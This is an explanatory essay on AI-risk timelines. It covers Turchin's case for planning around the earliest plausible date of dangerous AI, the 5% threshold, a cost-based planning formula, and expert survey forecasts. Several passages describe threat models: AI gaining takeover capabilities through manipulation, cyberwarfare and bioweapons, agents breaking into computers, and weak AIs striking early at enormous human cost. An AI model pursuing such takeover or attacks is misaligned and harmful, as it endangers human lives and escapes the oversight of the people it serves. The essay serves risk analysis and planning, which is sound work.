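# How Soon AI Could Become Catastrophically Dangerous, and How Much Risk Is Acceptable

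## The two questions and the terms they need

Catastrophically dangerous AI is AI that could cause a global catastrophe, or that people could use to cause one. Governments, AI companies and researchers who want to prevent such a catastrophe need to know roughly when this AI could exist, because safeguards take years to build. They also need to decide how much risk calls for action, because they would act too late if they waited for certainty, and they can't respond to every conceivable danger.

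Alexey Turchin, a researcher at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, addressed these two problems together in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, which he wrote at the end of 2018 and published in the journal *Futures* in 2019. He argues that planners should work from the earliest plausible date of dangerous AI rather than the median date, by which forecasters think it is as likely as not to have arrived. He also argues that planners should state the level of risk at which they will act. He proposes acting once the probability that dangerous AI arrives within a given period reaches 5%.

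### How the paper came about

Turchin was reacting to a change of mood among people who study AI. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, raised its estimate of the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within two decades, though it gave no number. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual tasks that people do. In 2018 the AI company OpenAI calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months and had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. Turchin also quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who that year put the chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years at about 15%. But he cites one critic, Tobias Baumann, who put the chance of dangerous AI in the next decade below 1%.

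An earlier draft, *Predictions of the Near-Term Global Catastrophic Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which Turchin posted for comment on the forum LessWrong, predicted roughly human-level performance around 2022–24 and perhaps some form of superintelligence before 2030. Reviewers advised him to remove concrete dates because they worried that a forecast of powerful AI arriving soon might push states to pursue it. Risk researchers call this an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading information. The paper appeared under a milder title, but the archived manuscript still includes a table of forecasting methods that gives years between 2021 and 2025 for the first 5% of probability.

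Two years after publication, Turchin put the date in the title, *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021). A LessWrong commenter had suggested almost exactly that title for the draft. Turchin explained that the hazard of doing so seemed to have gone, since states had already bet on AI and other people had published similar forecasts. He conceded that his earliest dates, 2021 and 2022, had proved wrong. He moved the earliest date to about 2025, then widened this to "before 2030" to allow for uncertainty. He also added a new route to danger, in which a state joins AI to its system of government.

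The probability used to define the earliest date also changed. The 2021 abstract uses a 10% probability of arrival, while the body of the text still uses 5% and the update note at the top refers to the first few per cent. A forecast reaches 10% later than 5%, so "before 2030" is not directly comparable with the older dates.

### What counts as dangerous AI

Turchin defines dangerous AI as "AI powerful enough to create global catastrophic risks". He wanted to escape the argument over whether a machine is really intelligent or conscious. Dangerous AI need not be AGI, and it might fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He describes three kinds:

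- AI that helps people make weapons or do other dangerous research. Biotechnology is his main example. The AI needs no aims of its own, because the person using it supplies them.
- AI that acts independently in the world, probably over the internet, and outperforms people at most tasks. The 2021 version adds that it would win most real-world conflicts with humans.
- AI that improves itself, doing the research that makes it more capable and then using the gain to do better research. Turchin calls this the most important kind, though the danger lies in what the system turns into.

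In 2021 Turchin thought that narrow AI, whose relevant ability lies in one field, might become useful for making weapons within about five years, and that independently self-improving AI was about ten years off. A date for "dangerous AI" is therefore the date of whichever kind comes first. Some kinds are also more disputed than others. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, write that the plausibility of AI outgrowing human control "remains highly contested". That dispute does not affect the weapons case, in which a person who means harm remains in control of the AI.

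The definition leaves open how bad a catastrophe has to be. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, count only human extinction or the end of civilization. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, sets a far lower threshold of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. Turchin and Denkenberger use Sotala's idea of a "major strategic advantage", a technological or other lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, but misname it "major decisive advantage". An AI that could kill ten million people might be far from able to end civilization. A forecaster who uses the lower threshold should therefore expect dangerous AI sooner, and readers need to know which threshold a forecast uses to interpret its date.

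### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Three better-known terms overlap with dangerous AI. The first, AGI, refers to the breadth of a system's abilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a demanding definition, "Exceptional AGI", which means matching at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It considers many of the most severe concerns likely to emerge at that level. Turchin similarly thinks most of the dangers cluster around human-level ability. But a system that excels in a single field could be dangerous well before then, and even AGI might not be dangerous if the world is well defended.

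Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, defined it by its consequences, as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That change may be for the better. Dangerous AI involves only bad outcomes, so, as Turchin remarks, a simpler system might be enough to cause them.

Superintelligence means AI far beyond people in practically every field. Sotala argues that focusing on it is a mistake. People worry about superintelligence because it would have the abilities needed to take over the world, and an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. He calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and discusses three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. This also answers the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions and no machine will lead in all of them, because a machine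 would only have to lead in the ones needed to take over.

### Four hard cases

Turchin's test case is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. It is completely benign, but it would tell anyone who asked how to build a weapon of mass destruction from parts that are easy to get. Turchin counts it as dangerous, and it is hard to disagree, because a benign machine can still help someone with bad intentions. If the company running the oracle makes it refuse such questions, dangerous AI has still arrived, because the definition depends on what AI is able to do. A thief or a clever user might still get at that ability. The refusals lower the chance that anyone uses the oracle to cause a catastrophe, which is a separate quantity. A design must also be built before it can do harm, so an oracle whose answers only a well-equipped expert could use is a weaker case than Turchin's.

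A genome-design model has no goals either, and it can do almost nothing except learn patterns from DNA sequences and write new ones. Turchin and Denkenberger list the use of narrow AI by bioterrorists among the neglected risks. They add that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not apply to narrow AI, which depends on the people who run it. Whether a model qualifies depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. In Turchin's 2019 manuscript, AI only has to help dangerous research along, but in one passage of the 2021 version it has to speed up the creation of weapons of mass destruction by several factors of ten, "making global catastrophe almost inevitable".

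Under the strict wording, a model that saves a specialist a few months would not count as dangerous. The strict wording also makes the outcome part of the definition, which is hard to reconcile with Turchin's remark, later in the same text, that "the ability does not mean necessity". Global nuclear war, for example, has been possible for decades and has not happened. A middle reading works better for estimating when AI could become dangerous, with a model counting as dangerous if it enables people to cause a global catastrophe that they could not otherwise cause.

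An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, might break into companies' computers but be unable to pay for its own servers or keep copies of itself running. Such an agent acts independently and does real harm, but it does not qualify, because break-ins at companies fall far short of a global catastrophe and Turchin's independent AI outperforms people at most tasks. Its inability to sustain itself does not rule it out. Sotala describes weak AIs that attack early, despite poor odds, because they expect a rival AI to make their chances even worse if they wait. Such an AI might kill hundreds of millions of people and still lose. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise note that a computer virus with some narrow AI in it becomes a global risk if the hardware it affects is spread around the world or can act globally. Whether the agent qualifies would depend on what the computers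 it breaks into control.

The state that combines AI with surveillance, economic planning and weapons fits the definition least well. Turchin argues that neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, learn from human data and so may stay close to human intelligence. Their power also grows with the information, money and weapons available to them, and an AI that already controls weapons does not need to invent any. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* also considers war, rating it high in severity and moderate in plausibility, and lists the automation of command and control as one destabilising factor.

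Nuclear states can cause a global catastrophe without any AI. As Sotala observes, whoever is authorised to use a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. The definition of dangerous AI should therefore depend on what the AI adds, because otherwise it would include any program connected to a launch system, however feeble. The state's system would qualify if, for instance, it made decisions too fast for commanders to check. But a political decision could bring that about without any advance in AI, in which case trends in computing power could not be used to predict the date.

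### Why the danger level moves

Turchin expects AI to become dangerous before it reaches superintelligence because he regards causing a catastrophe as a task like any other, whose difficulty depends on the tools available. He calls this difficulty the "computational complexity of omnicide", omnicide meaning the killing of everyone. As other technologies become cheaper and more powerful, the task requires less intelligence from an AI, or from a person with an AI's help.

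Let *A(t)* be the ability of the best AI at time *t*, and let *D(t)* be the ability needed to cause a catastrophe, given the other tools available at that time. Dangerous AI arrives when *A(t)* first reaches *D(t)*. If *A* rises while *D* falls, they meet sooner than they would if *D* stayed fixed. They could meet even if AI stopped improving. If *D* drops below what unaided people can do, the catastrophe no longer requires AI, as Turchin points out.

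Turchin uses "complexity" as an analogy. In computer science, the word refers to the resources a calculation needs as its input grows, but he gives no unit for comparing the difficulty of a catastrophe with the ability of an AI. Part of the difficulty is also not intellectual, since causing a catastrophe takes materials, money, practical skill and secrecy. Turchin also writes as though the difficulty could only fall. Sotala is more careful, noting that the level of offensive ability in biological warfare that poses a major risk depends on the world's defences, so better defences would raise *D*.

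So Turchin's conclusion that the threat is approaching fast does not follow from the falling difficulty alone. It also needs evidence that attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. The falling difficulty does show that the danger level changes over time and is not a fixed property of a model. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds it harmless and lets anyone download it. Five years later the model is unchanged, but cheaper laboratory services might let its users do far more with the same advice, or better defences might have made that advice useless. The result of a safety test can therefore become outdated, which matters most for models that nobody can recall.

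### Probability and risk

Turchin uses probability in the Bayesian sense, as a measure of how strongly he expects an event given the information he has. There is no other way to assign a probability to the arrival of dangerous AI, because it has never happened and so has no past frequency to count. Two forecasters can give different probabilities without either having a fact wrong, and one outcome seldom shows who judged better. Over many forecasts, though, one can check whether the events a person gave a 10% probability happened about 10% of the time.

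An annual probability covers one year, while a cumulative probability covers all the time up to a given date and never falls as that date gets later. If an event has the same chance *p* each year, given that it has not happened yet, its cumulative chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Turchin cites an estimate of about 1% a year for full-scale nuclear war, with a wide margin of uncertainty. At that rate, the chance is 4.9% over five years, 9.6% over ten and about 40% over fifty. The annual chance of dangerous AI is unlikely to stay constant. If it rose by one percentage point a year, from 1% in the first year to 5% in the fifth, the cumulative chance after five years would be about 14%. For dangerous AI, the arrival probability always means the cumulative chance that it exists by a given date.

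The median date is when the arrival probability reaches 50%. The earliest plausible date is a low percentile, such as the tenth, when the probability reaches 10%. The two dates can be far apart. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*) asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI able to do most human jobs. The median answers were 2022 for 10% and 2040 for 50%, a gap of 18 years. (The mean answer for 10% was 2036, because the form accepted years up to 5000 and a few very late answers raise the mean.) The year 2022 passed without such a machine, but this does not refute the forecast, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Turchin likewise says that the earliest time he gives is not a prediction of when AI will arrive.

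Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths has an expected toll of 10,000, the same as 10,000 certain deaths. Many people would not regard those as equally bad, so it helps to consider likelihood and severity separately too. Turchin uses the term "risk" more loosely. His "minimum acceptable level of AI risk" is a limit on the arrival probability alone, regardless of severity, and would ordinarily be called a maximum.

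### Arrival is not catastrophe

Much confusion in this subject comes from running together the chance that dangerous AI arrives, the chance of a catastrophe if it does, and the chance of an AI catastrophe overall. They are linked by a product. Because an AI catastrophe requires dangerous AI to exist,

overall chance = chance of arrival × chance of catastrophe given arrival.

If dangerous AI has a 50% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe once it arrives, the overall chance of catastrophe is 5%. It is also 5% if arrival has only a 5% chance but always leads to catastrophe. The first case mostly calls for making dangerous AI safe to live with, and the second almost entirely for preventing its arrival. The time periods also matter, because dangerous AI might arrive in 2030 but not cause a catastrophe until 2045. A catastrophe by 2030 is therefore less likely than one at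 any time after arrival.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the stages separately. He first asks whether it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that plans, understands its strategic position and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power. He then asks whether, if so, people will have strong incentives to build and deploy it, and continues through the further conditions that would lead to a catastrophe. Someone could be nearly certain of the first claim and still arrive at a small overall probability. Surveys sometimes skip the stages and ask only for the overall figure. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a majority of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. We can't tell from such an answer when a researcher expects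 dangerous AI or how safe they think it would be.

For simplicity, Turchin assumes that human-level AI would pose an existential risk as soon as it existed, though he admits that it might take years to become dangerous. His 5% is therefore not a 5% chance of disaster, and he does not seem to think disaster is imminent. According to proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious ai* (2021), he speculated that an AI would most probably not try to eliminate humankind within the next 100 years, but that it could happen in as little as ten.

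## Why plan for an early date and not the median

Forecasters usually summarize their expectations about AI as a median year, and planners tend to treat that year as a deadline. Turchin thinks this is a mistake when the event could be a disaster. It is easier to show that the median is the wrong deadline than that his 5% is the right figure.

### The bridge argument

Turchin begins with the example of an engineer responsible for a bridge's safety, who needs to know when the bridge could first fail. The date by which it has a 50% chance of having collapsed would be no use to her. An event has a 50% chance of happening before its median date, so if researchers finish their safety work at the median date for AGI, they finish too late in half of all cases. As Turchin puts it, "we will be dead in 50 percent of cases".

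The bridge comparison is useful for planning only if we choose a probability threshold. The earliest possible date of failure is always tomorrow, because any bridge has a minute chance of failing then. The engineer therefore has to decide how unlikely a failure she will prepare for.

A 50% chance that safety work finishes too late is a 50% chance of death only under further assumptions. One is that any superintelligence whose aims conflict with ours causes a global catastrophe, which Turchin himself doubts, since an AI might gain little by killing people. The others are that finished safety work succeeds and that half-finished work is worthless. If superintelligence sometimes proved harmless even when it arrived before the work was done, the chance of death would be below 50%. But work planned to finish by the median date would still be late half the time, which is enough to make the median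 a poor default.

### The five per cent rule

Turchin proposes that planners act when the cumulative probability of dangerous AI reaches 5%. He applies this to a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast rises by about 1.25 percentage points a year. Counting from 2017, the forecast reaches 5% in 2021, 6.25% in 2022 and 12.5% in 2027.

A 1.25% chance that AGI arrives in a given year is about 0.003% a day if spread evenly. Turchin calculates this because he reads the physicist Adrian Kent as holding that even the smallest risk of a global catastrophe is unacceptable. By that standard, the chance that AGI arrives tomorrow is already too high. But nobody can do much about a risk that close, so Turchin looks for a level of risk at which action would be useful.

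He never fixes the time frame, and Turchin's 2021 version drops the phrase. Without a time frame, the rule is of little use, because almost anyone who expects dangerous AI gives it more than a 5% chance of arriving eventually. A planner can fix this by choosing a period, such as the next ten years, and asking whether the probability of arrival in that period exceeds 5%, or by finding the date by which the probability reaches 5% and treating that as the deadline. Both methods give the same starting date if the period is the time that preparation takes. Someone who needs ten years to prepare should start when the chance of arrival within ten years reaches 5%.

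To support the figure, Turchin cites the estimate of about 1% a year for full-scale nuclear war and concludes that AI needs a comparable level of prevention. The numbers match over about five years, but one is the chance that a technology arrives and the other is the chance of a war. If one arrival in ten led to catastrophe, the survey's 1.25 points a year would amount to a 0.125% yearly chance of catastrophe, an eighth of the nuclear figure. Turchin avoids this problem only by assuming, for simplicity, that the danger begins on arrival. He also points out that the chance of nuclear war is assumed constant while the chance of AI is growing, which would justify increasing the prevention effort over time.

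Later in the manuscript he admits that it isn't easy to say what probability should worry us. Using the 10% from the 2021 abstract moves the deadline on the survey line from four years to eight. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 forum post, also treats the 10% date as the deadline for adequate preparation, and calls a 10% chance within ten years "crunch time".

### What would justify a particular percentile

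The right percentile depends on how much society loses by being late and by being early. Suppose safeguards become ready at date *T*. If dangerous AI arrives before *T*, society loses *a* for each year until the safeguards are ready. If it arrives after *T*, society loses *b* for each year the safeguards stand idle. The loss *b* includes salaries, any benefits of AI that the precautions delay, and other work the same people could have done.

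Let *F(T)* be the arrival probability at date *T*, and consider making the safeguards ready slightly later. With probability *F(T)*, the AI is already here, and the delay costs *a* per year. With probability 1 − *F(T)*, it isn't, and the delay saves *b* per year. Early on, *F* is small and waiting saves more than it costs. As *F* rises, the balance shifts, and the best date is where the two sides are equal:

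*a* × *F(T)* = *b* × (1 − *F(T)*), so *F(T)* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to stock before knowing how many people will want one. The formula gives the following results, with dates from the survey line:

| Cost of a year unready | Arrival probability at the best date | Years from the start of the line |
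|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* | 50% | about 45 (the survey's own median) |
| *a* = 4*b* | 20% | 16 |
| *a* = 9*b* | 10% | 8 |
| *a* = 19*b* | 5% | 4 |
| *a* = 99*b* | 1% | under 1 |

Planning for the median therefore makes sense only if a year without safeguards is no worse than a year of having them too soon, which is hard to believe when the danger is a global catastrophe. The 5% rule implies that a year without safeguards is 19 times as bad as a year of having them too soon, and the 10% version implies that it is nine times as bad. It is more useful to debate these ratios than a bare percentage.

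Preparation that takes *L* years should begin *L* years before the best date to finish. Turchin cites an estimate that a robust theory of AI safety would need about a decade of mathematical research. With a deadline four years off, researchers should have begun six years ago. If they begin now, they finish in year ten, by which time the probability of arrival is 12.5%. They should start now whichever percentile is used, but the percentile still affects how much it is worth to finish sooner. With *a* = 19*b*, finishing in year nine instead of year ten is worth up to about 1.4*b* in extra expense.

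The deadline may also fall before the AI arrives. An essay in Multiplier proposes that timelines should by default refer to when people will make the most important decisions. If the AI is four years away and those decisions come three years before it arrives, the deadline is only one year away.

The formula assumes that harm builds up with each unprepared year, so it doesn't fit a catastrophe that happens once and can't be undone. For such a catastrophe, putting off readiness for a year saves *b*, the yearly cost of idle safeguards, but risks a loss *K* if AI arrives that year. Society should be ready as soon as the chance of AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, exceeds *b*/*K*. At 1.25% a year, society should be ready from the outset if *K* is more than 80 times *b*. If only one unprepared arrival in ten ends in catastrophe, the loss from the catastrophe has to be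 more than 800 times *b*.

Human extinction would easily pass either test unless the safeguards were enormously expensive. So on Turchin's assumption that arrival could mean death, waiting until the cumulative probability reaches 5% looks too relaxed. The better defence of waiting is that acting early might not help.

### Whether anyone can forecast the first 5%

Both formulas take the forecast as given, but the early tail is the hardest part of a forecast to get right because, unlike the median, it depends on scenarios that most forecasters consider unlikely. Turchin's 5% point, at year four, falls just outside the range of five to 25 years over which he describes the survey curve as almost straight. He argues that dismissing the early figures as noise would be arbitrary and that it may be more prudent to take them at face value.

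Over a decade, the survey line gives 12.5%, more than ten times Tobias Baumann's estimate of under 1%. One argument for such a low figure, which now looks weak, was that AI had produced no ground-breaking result since a program beat a champion at Go in 2016, and that technologies usually improve smoothly. Critics wanted to see a single system do well across many different tasks, and by 2021 Turchin could cite the language model GPT-3 as a sign that powerful universal AI was possible.

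The other argument is that ignorance can't justify a probability of 10%. We are also ignorant about advanced nanotechnology, nuclear war and the collapse of the financial system. If we gave each of twenty independent upheavals a 10% chance per decade, the chance of at least one in a decade would be 88%, and such upheavals have been rarer than that. This seems right, so a forecaster who gives dangerous AI 5% or more needs positive evidence from trends, tests or informed opinion. But the comparison is weaker for wars and financial crises, because we can estimate their rates from past cases, which we can't do for AGI.

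The disagreement doesn't always affect the plan. If being unready for a year is 19 times as bad as being ready a year too early, a planner should be ready by the time the probability reaches 5%, so it matters whether the probability for the decade is 1% or 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the planner should be preparing under either forecast.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues against waiting for a better forecast, because a clear signal won't come in time. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Outsiders had even less chance of predicting these breakthroughs than the people who made them.

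Yudkowsky's title refers to an experiment in which a room filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. He concludes that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt about the danger. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and he expects no equivalent for AGI. He suggests that anyone who finds a forecast too uncertain to act on should imagine that everyone else believed it and thought it right to act. If they would then stop hesitating, the forecast's uncertainty was not what held them back.

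Two examples can't show how often experts are too pessimistic, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when the event was decades off. His claim that timing is rarely predictable more than a year or two ahead also makes it hard to calculate a 5% date. But sensible probabilities are still possible when timing is uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. The player gets no warning but can still calculate the exact chance of having rolled a 1 by any point. It is 5% after the first roll and passes 50% only on the fourteenth.

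Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should lead everyone to spread their probability over a wide range of dates. He defines transformative AI partly as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong. His median for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He contrasts this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median is 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

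Those medians are eight years apart, but the two men's 10% dates are about 2029 and 2027. The comparison is loose because the men are forecasting different things. But when people think arrival could be near, their early dates can't differ much, because none can fall before the present. The early date may therefore be less contentious than the median, even though its probability is less reliable.

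Ord argues that uncertainty is no excuse to carry on as usual. He imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and does nothing, because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

### What early planning costs

Turchin himself raises the objection that quick attempts to ban AI, which he expects to fail, would damage slower work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In the formula, this raises *b*, because acting too early then harms useful work as well as wasting money. If *b* doubles and *a* stays the same, the planning percentile rises from 5% to about 9.5%, which is still far below the median.

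Rushed and slow measures compete more in some cases than in others. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that changes in forecasts seldom matter to someone with a strong intervention. A campaign for a pause may well be worth running on almost any forecast. But the case for the pause itself depends more on the forecast, because a pause would mean giving up far more if dangerous AI were forty years away than if it were four.

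Wiblin (2026) reports in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence and thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one, because the danger will be easier to see as systems improve. If he is right, some measures will be easier to adopt later, and the useful early work is to prepare for them, for instance by developing ways to verify an agreement.

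People who advocate planning for early dates can also lose credibility when those dates pass. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster names the date by which dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving, it will pass without incident 19 times out of 20. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point from which they can complain that the prediction failed. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although its authors had meant it as an illustration. If dangerous AI arrives later, a discredited group will have more time to act but less influence. Ord recommends communicating the whole range of dates, which helps, though journalists may still report only the earliest year.

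### Plans that pay off only with more time

A single deadline can also lead people to abandon work that takes years to produce results. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field, completing a doctorate or rising through a government department. Wiblin reports Ord's view that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value and still be the best choice if, without that loss, it would do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternatives.

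Ord's one in five is four times the five per cent rule's threshold for action, and he agrees that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. He sees no contradiction in also writing a book. The rule is about when someone in society should be preparing, not what each person should work on. He worries that people who already specialise in AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. He would rather they divided the work, with some working on what can be finished now and others on what takes a decade.

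Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that some work for a distant date, like work for a near one, can't be put off without loss. A movement or a body of trained researchers grows by compounding, so the early years matter. The note compares how much good extra effort would do if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Extra effort may do more good in the early futures because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem and the risk that AI seizes control is probably higher. But the later futures allow more time to gather money, people and understanding.

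Two people estimated for the note how much more valuable the future would be with a 2035 date than with a 2027 one, if humans stay in control. One estimated about 30% and the other about 50%. On the higher figure, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case. They conclude that efforts to prevent a takeover probably do the most good if AI research becomes automated in two to ten years. Within that range, they think researchers who can start now are best placed to help if automation comes early, and funders if it comes late. They think efforts to improve a future in which humans keep control probably do the most good if automation takes longer than ten years.

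These numbers are very uncertain. The estimators say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 case highest. But the simple formula still needs correcting, because it treats a year of unreadiness as equally harmful whenever it falls. If the stakes and the chance of making a difference vary with the arrival date, planners have to weight each date by both its probability and what they could achieve if AI arrived then. This gives early dates more weight for some kinds of work and less for others.

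### Two readings of "minimum acceptable level"

Turchin calls his 5% the "minimum acceptable level of AI risk", which can mean either the lowest probability of dangerous AI arriving that calls for action or the highest risk of catastrophe that society may tolerate. A town might start filling sandbags at a 5% chance of a flood without accepting a 5% chance that everyone drowns.

The paper mostly treats 5% as a trigger for action, although the word "acceptable" suggests a limit on what to tolerate. Turchin applies the figure to arrival and uses the nuclear comparison to argue for prevention efforts. He places the risk at the "yellow level" of a colour-coded scale, meaning it is significant enough to deserve attention. Treated as a limit, his rule would allow a chance of human extinction of just under 5% if arrival led to extinction, far more than regulators in other fields would ever permit.

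Turchin's response to a deadline that comes too soon also suggests that 5% is not a limit on the risk society could tolerate. If it were, crossing it would oblige developers to stop. He instead offers a "plan B", which he considers much less likely to work than a full theory of safety but better than nothing. It includes confining AI systems and limiting their abilities, international agreements, a simple version of safety theory that developers could use straight away, and a single project that would gather the best minds to do excellent safety work and reach AGI before anyone else. A government could therefore follow the 5% rule exactly while building dangerous AI, and it would still have to decide how large a chance of catastrophe to accept.

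## Dates from surveys, computing power and historical curves

Applying the five per cent rule requires a forecast. In his 2018 manuscript, Turchin collected forecasts based on expert surveys, comparisons between computers and brains, trends in neural networks, the history of the atomic bomb, growth curves for all of human history, and the age of AI research. Nearly all of them gave an earliest date between 2021 and 2025, and he treated their agreement as evidence. All the dates in that range had passed by December 2026.

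Most of these methods estimate when AI will reach human level. Turchin applies them to dangerous AI because he thinks the dangers cluster around that level. These methods can't be used to predict when a narrow system might help someone make a biological weapon.

### Surveys of experts

Turchin's survey line comes from 2016. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 replied.

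Each person supplied three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves year by year. The combined forecast reached 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. Turchin read a 5% chance by 2021 from the combined curve.

Averaging matters most in the early years, which are the ones Turchin needs. Suppose nine researchers see a 1% chance of human-level AI by some date and a tenth sees a 60% chance. The mean is 6.9% but the median is 1%, so the early part of an averaged curve mostly reflects the few people who expect AI soon. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 edition of the survey using medians and also merged two versions of the question. Together, these changes moved the 20% date from 2031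 to 2048. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and there is a good case for using the mean in planning, because a planner who can't tell which of the ten researchers is right shouldn't ignore the one who says 60%. But if the mean is used, the 5% date depends on a small number of people, some of whom may have answered carelessly.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show the same effect at the 10% level, where the typical respondent put the date five years away with one wording and ten with the other.

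The gap is even larger when the question is about jobs. In the 2016 forecast, the chance of automating all occupations reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Nobody has explained the gap. If Turchin had used the question about jobs, his survey's 10% date would have been 2036 instead of 2025.

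Survey forecasts also depend on who is asked. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that attendees of the one devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of the other two. Turchin cites a poll from that conference, in which 37% expected human-like AI within five to ten years, but doesn't mention that its audience was unusual.

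Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported a 2019 survey with a 50% date of 2060, and a 2022 survey gave the same date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers done after ChatGPT came out, put the 50% date at 2047, thirteen years earlier. The 10% date moved only from 2029 to 2027. Turchin, by contrast, thought that survey medians were drifting slightly later as years passed without AGI.

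Researchers have tended to predict dates that are too late for tasks a computer can do alone. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* dates that ability to 2023 or 2024. That doesn't show how far off the 2047 date for "every task" is, because those tasks include manual work such as wiring a house, which researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to do in 17 years.

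Newer forecasts disagree by decades. According to 80,000 Hours, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033 in February 2026. The median forecast had been 50 years away in 2020 and then fell, but over the year to February 2026 both dates moved two years later. The Metaculus definition of AGI is too strict in requiring some robotics and too loose in not requiring the ability to carry out long projects. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports almost the same dates from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026, but people who think AGI is far off are less likely to attend such a summit.

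The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, they put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term questions, and their median was 2047.

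| Forecasters | Asked | Early date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | 10% by 2025 | 2061 |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2022 | 10% by 2029 | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | 25% by 2029 | 2033 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 25% by 2030 | 2033 |
| Expert panel, if AGI comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 25% by 2039 | 2050 |

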